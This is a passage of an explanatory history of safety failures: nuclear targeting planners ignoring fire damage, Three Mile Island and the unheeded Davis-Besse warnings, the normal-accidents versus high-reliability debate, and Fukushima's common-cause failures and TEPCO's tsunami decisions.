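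The planning staff responded in June 1961 with a study of its damage criteria. The study concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city where none had. Theodore Postol, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a mass fire did burn there, and that Nagasaki's sloping valley acted like a fireplace and drew the flames uphill.

By this time a defence secretary, a presidential adviser and the head of the Navy had all raised the problem. Better information sharing would probably not have changed the result, because the planners already knew about the objection and had rejected it.

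### Brode's method and how it was nearly adopted

In the late 1970s Brode began developing a method for predicting fire damage, with money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and later the Defense Nuclear Agency. In 1983 he and Richard Small argued that fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage. They reasoned that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large-area fire develops quickly despite uncertainties such as the weather. Later that year a public controversy began over "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, and this brought Brode more funding.

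By the early 1990s his team was working with war planners and defence intelligence staff. They predicted the combined damage from fire and blast for 50 sample targets, then 300, and showed how to fit the results into VNTK. The government came close to adopting the method in early 1991 but had shelved it by the end of the year. Eden attributes the decision to the changed situation after the Cold War and to the team's failure to persuade senior officers that adopting the method was necessary and feasible.

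One of those officers was Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. "Whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse." He also doubted that anyone could predict it.

Colley's view makes some sense for a commander who must be certain of destroying a target and so counts only the damage he can rely on. But leaving out fire is incautious when a president wants to know how many civilians would die, or a legislature is deciding how many warheads to buy, because it understates the deaths and overstates the number of warheads needed.

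Interest in fire damage revived in the mid-1990s, and Brode reviewed the subject at a defence workshop in September 2004. A month later, Eden found a small effort to predict unintended fire damage but no programme to include fire as a way of destroying intended targets. The war plan is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has changed.

### The dispute in Physics Today

Eden's *Whole World on Fire* won a major prize in sociology, but the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) gave it a hostile review, under the same title, in *Physics Today*. He read the book as a conspiracy theory. He himself saw poorly paid people working under pressure, ordinary bureaucratic inertia, and a lack of reliable methods for calculating mass fires before the 1980s. He also thought Eden had chosen an example that made blast look weak.

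Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that the reviewer had got her example wrong by describing a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level and a comparison with a 10-kiloton bomb, neither of which she discussed. She also denied alleging a conspiracy and said she had argued vigorously against such explanations. Lewis and Brode, who had both worked on weapons effects for decades, agreed that there had been no conspiracy and largely supported her history. Lewis thought his own community had lapsed into a kind of "group-think".

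Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, apologised for the wrong figures but kept his objection about height. A burst high above the ground spreads blast damage over a larger area, and the best height grows with the cube root of the weapon's power. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, so a comparable height for a weapon 20 times as powerful is about 1,800 × 2.7, or roughly 5,000 feet, rather than the 1,500 feet Eden had used.

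This objection is partly right. A planner who wanted to knock down as many ordinary buildings as possible would choose the higher burst, and fire damage would then extend less far beyond blast damage. But Brode points out that the Pentagon is a massive building with vital functions several levels below ground, and that a burst at 1,500 feet would do much to collapse it. The Defense Nuclear Agency's estimate that fire damage reaches two to five times as far as blast damage also does not depend on Eden's example.

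Eden's argument is also compatible with Zimmerman's claim that blast destroyed a larger area than fire at Hiroshima. The area destroyed by fire grows faster with a weapon's power than the area destroyed by blast, so blast can destroy more at 15 kilotons even if fire destroys more at 300. Eden makes her claim mainly for weapons of about 100 kilotons or more and for targets in or near cities. A mass fire would add little to the damage at an isolated missile silo.

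The lack of early methods is a good reason for leaving fire out of the plans of 1950, but a much weaker one for leaving it out in 1991. Eden's book tries to explain why nobody had developed a method. Brode believes that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. He admits that he is not neutral, but Zimmerman himself concedes that the targeting agencies failed to change for five decades "even when new and good information was provided".

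Planners also tolerated a fair amount of uncertainty about blast. According to the agency's 1990 guide, predictions of blast range can be wrong by as much as 30 per cent either way. Because area varies with the square of range, the area of blast damage could be from about half to 1.7 times the prediction. Leaving out fire because it is uncertain amounts to assuming it does no damage, which is almost certainly wrong for a large weapon over a city. People made a similar mistake in the experiments on omitted causes, when they gave too little weight to whatever the diagram left out.

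### How well scientists can predict fire now

Eden's weakest point is her confidence in the science. In her 2006 response she describes two groups of researchers. One modelled fire as spreading piece by piece and concluded that nobody could predict a firestorm. Brode and Postol, in the other group, treated the burning region as a whole and argued that a large enough fire creates its own winds. Eden found the second group convincing and wrote the book as if the question were settled. She acknowledged that this was risky and that the physicists she trusted might be wrong.

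The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, gives some support to both sides. It states that nuclear explosions cause significant fires, which can merge into firestorms if there is enough fuel and atmospheric conditions are favourable. With less fuel, the fire may instead spread as a wind-driven front. Humidity, terrain and collapsed buildings significantly affect how fires start and spread, and existing models cannot capture these effects well, especially in cities. The study also warns that historical city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and safety standards have changed.

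That makes it harder to accept Eden's claim that fire damage is "as accurately predictable as blast". But the comparison is not straightforward, because the study also criticises models of weapons effects in general for oversimplified physics. Its committee ran no models of its own and was asking about smoke and climate. A war planner needs to know whether a target will burn, but not how much soot rises into the stratosphere. Some of the study's largest uncertainties therefore matter less for targeting, although those about ignition and spread matter for both targeting and climate.

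The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. The National Academies recommend that research groups run their models on common problems and compare the results. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the climate question is still contentious.

The study also lists how blast affects fire among the things scientists do not understand well. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Test engineers could have studied this in the 1950s but deliberately kept the two effects apart. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere then ended large-scale experiments of that kind.

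## Three Mile Island and the dispute over whether such accidents can be prevented

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania turned down the emergency cooling water during a leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted. More than a year earlier, engineers at the company that built the reactor had written down the warning the operators needed, but it never reached them. This failure differed from that of the American war planners, who heard the case for counting fire damage and rejected it. The accident started a long argument among social scientists and engineers about whether good organisation can prevent such accidents.

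President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, blamed a series of "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" and concluded that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident.

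### A leak that looked like too much water

The water that cools this type of reactor is at 500 to 600°F (260 to 315°C), and only high pressure stops it from boiling. Kemeny compares this to a pressure cooker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979). A tank called the pressurizer maintains the pressure. It holds water and a cushion of steam. In normal operation there is no steam anywhere else in the cooling system, so operators could use the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held.

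The accident began at about 4 a.m., while workers were clearing a blocked filter in a separate water system. The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the reactor could no longer shed its heat in the usual way. Within seconds, pressure rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after a test, so their water didn't reach the steam generators for eight minutes.

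The relief valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a damaging surge in pressure. They therefore cut the emergency injection, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres) a minute to less than 100 (about 380 litres). According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the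 injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The control room made the leak harder to diagnose. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. A control room operator had complained about such problems after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had changed nothing. In the end, a supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

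Nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. The Kemeny Commission put the release at 13 to 17 curies, compared with 7.5 million curies retained in the cooling system. It also estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. The commission wrote its report before anyone could look inside the reactor, and it underestimated how much fuel had melted. Engineers discovered the full extent of the melting in the 1980s.

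### The same fault at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, stresses in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the Three Mile Island accident. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection.

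Two differences from Three Mile Island saved Davis-Besse from serious damage. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after the shutdown, and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. The incident was a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event that shows part of the path to a later accident.

Engineers at B&W soon understood this. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, who had looked into the incident, wrote to several managers that customers might need better guidance on emergency injection. James Walters, who worked in the department that served those customers, wrote back to disagree. He thought the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly given their training. That training assumed that pressure and water level would move in the same direction during a leak, but at Davis-Besse they had moved in opposite directions.

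Kelly turned to Bert Dunn, who was in charge of analysing emergency cooling. In February 1978 Dunn wrote to the licensing manager that if the same event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He proposed a rule for when operators could safely turn the injection down. A week later he sent a version revised to meet the service department's comments, and he believed this had settled the matter.

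It had not, because the service staff still worried that Dunn's rule would let the system go solid, and they held it back. In August one of their managers, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch, the head of another department, to resolve the question. Karrasch had not answered in writing when the Three Mile Island accident happened nearly eight months later. B&W sent its customers new instructions only after the accident.

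Warnings from outside B&W did not reach the plants either. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had also worked out how the level could rise as the pressure fell. His analysis went to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's expert advisory committee, but none of them passed it on to the plants.

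The Kemeny Commission concluded that B&W and the NRC had "disregarded" these warnings. That is fair to the NRC, but it leaves out a real disagreement within B&W. Dunn worried about an uncovered core, while the service staff worried about burst pipes, and both can happen. Nobody was responsible for weighing the two dangers against each other by a fixed date. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, since each department did its own work and nobody set out to hide anything.

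Hindsight is less of a problem here than in many cases. Dunn described the mechanism, named the wrong action and proposed a specific instruction that an operator could have used. People at three organisations also identified the danger separately. But B&W's files must have held plenty of other worries, and nobody has counted them.

### Why the regulator looked at larger leaks

The NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. If a plant could survive that, it seemed reasonable to think it could survive a smaller leak. But a large rupture is obvious and automatic systems deal with it, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene and make it worse.

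The government's research should have cast doubt on this approach. The Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. By the time of the accident, American reactors had run for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission thought, based on the study's figures, that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs.

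The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared eight investigations of the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but thought most of them unimportant given its strategy. The war planners had likewise known about fire and set it aside.

### Perrow's normal accidents

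The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident for the Kemeny Commission, was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents however well people run them. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

Perrow's argument depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar or unexpected interactions between parts, which people either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling leaves people little time to intervene once a fault occurs. The examples below come from a chart on which Perrow placed whole industries along these two dimensions.

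| | Simple, predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Nuclear plants are complex and can fail quickly. In a university, which is also complex, two departments that misunderstand each other usually have weeks to sort it out. Dams can fail quickly too, but engineers know fairly well how. At Three Mile Island, a blocked filter, closed valves, a stuck valve and a misleading light combined within minutes, and the operators had to act before they understood what was happening.

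Perrow thought no organisation could fully solve this, because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. People need freedom to investigate and improvise when an interaction is unfamiliar, but they need drilled, centrally prescribed responses when it happens too fast for them to confer. A plant that trains its operators to follow the procedure exactly will do badly when the procedure is wrong, and one that lets them improvise may lose control of a fast fault it had planned for.

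Extra safety devices can make a system less safe because each one adds parts that can fail or interact, and people may take more risks when they know there is a backup. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives Challenger as another example. Each booster joint had a second O-ring, which helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed, but both rings failed.

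Perrow concluded that society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

### Problems with Perrow's theory

Three Mile Island itself fits Perrow's theory less well than one might expect. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that it was not a normal accident, because the Davis-Besse incident had given clear warning of it. A defender of Perrow could reply that the operators still couldn't see what was happening, and that if B&W had sent out Dunn's instruction, some other combination of faults would have surprised operators later. That may be true, but Perrow's claim would then be that some accident will happen eventually, which is hard to test, and not that nobody could have foreseen this one.

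Leveson and colleagues also object that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining ranks fairly low but has always been dangerous. They cite chemical plants and oil refineries as examples of manufacturing plants with high accident rates. This is a little unfair, because Perrow gave petrochemical plants their own chapter and treated them as complex and tightly coupled.

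Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart could not explain those accidents. To avoid this, someone would have to classify individual designs without looking at their accident records. Leveson and colleagues recommend doing so, since two plants in the same industry can differ greatly. They suspect that Perrow generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design dominated.

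### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters. Scholars had generally assumed that organisations learn by trial and error. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later collection of work in this tradition, recalls how interesting it was to find groups for whom "the first error was the last trial". The researchers spent time at American air traffic control centres, with the managers of an electricity grid and on two aircraft carriers. Later research also covered firefighting teams.

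On the carriers, they saw authority move to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe. In an often repeated story, a seaman on one carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The commander diverted the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day he publicly praised the seaman.

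The psychologist Karl Weick and the management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five practices from such observations. The last column below applies each practice to the events before Three Mile Island.

| Practice | What it means | Before Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small faults as signs of larger ones | Treat Davis-Besse as a near accident |
| Reluctance to simplify | Question familiar explanations | Check whether level and pressure always fall together |
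| Sensitivity to operations | Watch what front-line staff are facing | Act on the operator's complaint about the control room |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise recovering from surprises | Rehearse small leaks on a simulator |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Give Dunn the final say on emergency injection |

These are sensible suggestions, but the last one would have been hard to follow at B&W. Dunn was an expert on cooling the core, and the service staff knew more about how operators worked, so each could have claimed the right to decide.

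### How dangerous were the places they studied?

Roberts suggested identifying these organisations by asking how many times they could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organisation qualified if the answer was "on the order of tens of thousands". Dulac and colleagues think this test is far too easy to pass. In many hazardous activities something could go wrong at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. They recommend comparing accident rates for similar activities over the same period, and add that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

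They also doubt that the sites test Perrow's theory at all. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit movement between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The carriers operated in peacetime and could delay or divert flights in bad weather. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas interactive complexity in Perrow's sense means that people cannot know this.

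The criticism is mostly convincing, although it has the same circularity that Perrow admitted. If critics call any system with a good record loosely coupled, nothing could count against Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues avoid this for air traffic control by pointing to particular design features, such as the sectors and the spacing between aircraft. Those features also suggest that engineers can sometimes make a dangerous activity less tightly coupled, a practical conclusion that neither side emphasised.

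### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, looked for a case where the two theories made different predictions. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined how the American military handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War. If the Berkeley researchers were right, the military should have been one of the safest organisations in the world, because its leaders cared intensely about preventing an accidental war and it had ample money, many backup systems, constant training and strict discipline. Perrow's theory predicted that the archives would contain combinations of failures that nobody had planned for.

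Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, including Volk Field in Wisconsin, where someone had wired it wrongly, so it signalled interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

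Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

Sagan's most telling example for Perrow's view of safety devices is a bomber crash in Greenland. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked or had only lost contact. On 21 January 1968 one of these aircraft, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion at the base would have looked very much like the Soviet attack the flights were meant to confirm or rule out.

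Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. But as Leveson and colleagues note, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so a reader could take the same near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences. At Volk Field, for example, an officer stopped the aircraft. Sagan also could not count the dangerous moments that had passed without trouble, so he could not calculate a failure rate.

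Sagan's evidence about learning counts more clearly against the Berkeley researchers. If these organisations learned as the researchers described, near misses should have led to frank reports and thorough corrections. Sagan found that officials often played near misses down, blamed individuals or kept the details from other units. They had careers and budgets to protect, and secrecy made it easier to hide problems. Perrow's two properties do not explain this behaviour, so Sagan added organisational politics to the theory.

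### Reliable work can still be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Dulac and colleagues stress that employees can do their jobs reliably and still make an accident more likely, particularly when the organisation's main goal is not safety.

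Three Mile Island shows the difference between reliability and safety. The indicator light worked as designed but misled the operators. They reliably followed their training when the pressurizer filled up, which is the point of Derivan's title. Safety required different training and a light connected to the valve's actual position. Making the existing light more dependable or drilling the operators harder in the same procedures would not have helped.

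The distinction also weakens Perrow's case against building dangerous systems. He showed that adding backups has limits, but backups mainly make a function more reliable. Dulac and colleagues consider them among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety. They prefer to replace a hazardous material, remove needless complexity or loosen the links between parts, none of which has to add new ways to fail. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever causes a ship to sink.

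However, simpler and looser designs are often less efficient, so a company under pressure may not choose them. The authors admit that how much risk to accept is partly a moral and political question, so engineers can inform the decision but not settle it. Leveson's own method for finding unsafe interactions is discussed later, with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Passing experience between plants

In December 1979, without waiting for this debate to be settled, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its staff collect fault reports from every plant, pick out the important ones and send recommendations to the other plants. Teams that include people from other utilities visit each plant and check, among other things, whether it has acted on these recommendations. INPO would now be an obvious place outside the manufacturer to send a memo like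 Dunn's.

INPO gives its grades privately to the head of the utility. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that this works because another serious accident anywhere would threaten every nuclear company, so executives put pressure on the weakest plants. Privacy probably makes staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check INPO's work.

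The NRC set up its own office to analyse operating experience and put Michelson, the engineer whose warning had led to no action, in charge. It also started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, in which analysts estimate the probability that each incident would have led to severe damage. Suppose a relief valve sticks open at a plant where operators would wrongly cut the injection one time in five, and in one in ten of those cases would then fail to close the second valve in time. The incident scores 1/5 × 1/10, or 2 per cent. The NRC classes an incident as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. The NRC can therefore rank harmless incidents by what they might have become, which nobody had done for the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

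### Whether it worked

Performance did improve a great deal. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by around 2000 it had fewer than one. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. The rate before Three Mile Island, one accident per 400 reactor-years, would have led to about eleven accidents over that period.

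One accident is a poor basis for a rate, though. If the true rate had been one accident per 2,000 reactor-years all along, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 4,500. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules, utilities bought better simulators and control rooms changed over the same years. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so there are no plants outside it to compare with.

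The clearest failure came at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers there found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about six inches (15 centimetres) deep in the steel lid of the reactor. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. Engineers in France had found cracks in similar fittings in 1991, and American plants had reported others more recently. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up adequately on these earlier cases. This time the information had reached other plants, but the people who received it did not think it urgent. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run for several weeks past the proposed inspection date.

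The precursor programme did rate the hole as significant, at about six in a thousand, but the NRC published its preliminary analysis only in September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery. Analysts also need a model of how an incident could have led to damage before they can score it, so they may give a low score, or none, to an incident that points to a danger missing from their models.

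## Fukushima Daiichi and failures with a common cause

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and left only one of its 13 emergency diesel generators supplying power. Each reactor had several backups, but a single flood could disable nearly all of them. Fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Scoring the plant's earlier incidents the way the American precursor programme does would probably not have revealed the danger, because the plant's probability studies did not include water getting into the buildings.

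### What the earthquake and the wave destroyed

Three of the plant's six reactors were running that afternoon when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. They shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and removing that heat takes electricity. The earthquake had damaged power lines and substation equipment, which cut the plant off from the grid. The diesel generators started as designed.

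According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the first wave came about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. Ten minutes later a second wave ran up to a height of 14 to 15 metres, while the reactor buildings stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea.

Ten of the generators needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the pumps that supplied it. The other three were air-cooled and seem to have survived, but the switchgear that carried current from two of them was in a basement that flooded. Only the third, at Unit 6, kept supplying power.

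The plant's batteries should have lasted eight hours. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the water reached the batteries or their connections, and power failed within about 15 minutes. Unit 1 also had a cooling system that could run without pumps, but when the circuits meant to seal off a broken pipe lost power, they closed the system's valves. Staff at the plant and at head office kept assuming the system was working, according to the December 2011 interim report of the government's Investigation Committee.

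The crews now had to bring in water and electricity from elsewhere. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), written by a commission that Japan's parliament appointed, says that the earthquake had broken up the roads and that the wave had scattered debris, swept away vehicles and torn off manhole covers, leaving open holes. The plant's internal mobile phones had also failed. By the operator's calculations, the fuel in Unit 1 began to suffer damage at about 18:50, just over three hours after the wave.

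### The arithmetic of shared failures

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Suppose a generator fails to start once in every 100 attempts. If two such generators fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts (100 × 100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank. The probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Each generator also has a 0.009 probability of failing for its own reasons, so the probability that both do is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly once in 900 attempts, which is about eleven times the probability that the simple multiplication gives.

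| Generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A third generator hardly helps, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. This problem is simpler than the one Perrow worried about, which was that backups add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. The same calculation applies outside engineering, for instance to several AI companies that rely on one contractor.

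This calculation is the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. Beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, here 0.1. The model is popular because it needs only one number beyond the ordinary failure rate, and records of simultaneous failures are scarce. It assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, which is too pessimistic if some causes disable only two generators out of three. Later models add more numbers to account for these partial failures.

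A more serious limitation is that analysts estimate beta from past failures, which mostly have everyday causes such as bad fuel or a repeated maintenance error. A value of 0.1 may describe those failures well but is useless for a tsunami, when beta is close to 1. It makes more sense to treat the flood as a separate event. If a flood that disables every generator occurs once in 1,000 years, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of experiencing one, however many generators it has. Geologists had found signs of large tsunamis near Fukushima at roughly that interval, but analysts can calculate the risk only if they first include such a flood among the events they consider.

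### What the operator's engineers knew

The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated the height of a possible tsunami several times.

| When | Basis of the estimate | Height | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A tsunami from Chile in 1960, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | A method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m | Made some improvements |
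| 2008 | A government assessment of earthquakes along the coast | 15.7 m | Asked the Society to study the question |
| 2008 | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Over 9 m | Treated the model as unfinished |
| 2009 | The Society's method with newer data on the seabed and tides | 6.1 m | Raised the motors of some pumps |

The Society's method relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake would cause a tsunami directly off Fukushima. But in July 2002, five months after the Society published the method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench, according to TEPCO's summary.

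Most of what happened inside TEPCO after that became public only when its engineers testified at a criminal trial from 2017. Okuyama (2026) reconstructed the decisions from that evidence in *TEPCO and its governance*. By about December 2007 the company's civil engineers had decided to adopt the government's assessment. The calculation of 15.7 metres followed in spring 2008, and the engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall.

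On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment. The design height would not change until the Society answered. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". A colleague expected the Society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, so he thought the defences would come a little late. Their manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to gain time.

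Asking a professional society to review an uncertain estimate isn't unreasonable, but Muto's decision left the plant without extra protection in the meantime. The review was still going on when the tsunami came more than two and a half years later. The second most senior manager in the department responsible admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for opposing the higher figure. His superior, Masao Yoshida, who was in charge of the plant during the accident, later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject.

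Muto's referral of the question to the Society also blocked cheaper measures, because it left the water level unsettled. The civil engineers could design a seawall, but they knew little about what water would do inside a reactor building. In 2009 they proposed a team that would include people from other groups who knew about the pumps and electrical equipment. When Sakai approached the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of the plant's equipment, the manager questioned whether busy manufacturers could be given a problem with no settled water level, and Sakai had to agree.

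Watertight doors and switchgear on a higher floor would have helped against a wide range of floods, so the equipment engineers could have started work on them without knowing the exact height of a tsunami. But they had not done the tsunami calculations themselves, so they had less reason to think the work was urgent. The civil engineers also had little access to senior managers. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet senior managers in the smoking room.

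Muto and Yoshida had heard the figure and set it aside, so for them the danger was an overridden risk. For TEPCO as a whole it was also an unpooled risk, because the people who understood tsunamis never worked on the problem with the people who understood the equipment.

### Separate rules for earthquakes, floods and severe accidents

The regulators divided the subject in a similar way. In 2001 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote Japan's safety guides, began a five-year revision of its guide on earthquakes. The Investigation Committee points out that the panel revising it did not include a tsunami specialist. The new guide had only a short clause on tsunamis, which set no criteria for judging a plant's defences.

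In 1992 the government started another programme, for severe accidents, in which the reactor core is damaged. It asked operators to consider only causes inside the plant, such as broken machinery and human error, and made their measures voluntary. The people preparing for severe accidents therefore did not have to consider tsunamis. The committee listed the harmful effects of specialisation as one reason the preparation was poor.

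The parliamentary commission, NAIIC, was much harsher. It found that TEPCO and the licensing authority, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that regulators had colluded with the operators by telling them they need not consider a total loss of power and then asking them to write the justification.

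TEPCO gave the agency its estimate of more than 15 metres on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. On 3 March its staff had met officials drafting a new edition of the government's earthquake assessment. Okuyama writes that the draft mentioned huge tsunamis hitting the coast repeatedly, and that TEPCO asked for different wording. A revised draft on 8 March added that there was too little data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred.

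### Where the investigations disagree

NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. TEPCO's own report of June 2012 claimed that its employees could not have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami. The IAEA partly supports this claim, since Japanese scientists had not thought a magnitude 9.0 earthquake credible off Fukushima. But earthquakes of that size had struck Chile and Alaska, also on the Pacific, in the 1960s. TEPCO also did not need to expect one to foresee a large tsunami, because its calculation had produced a wave of about 15 metres from an earthquake of only magnitude 8.3.

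That calculation gave TEPCO a good reason to protect the plant. But the close match between its 15.7 metres and the actual wave was partly luck, because it assumed a smaller earthquake than the real one, with a different source.

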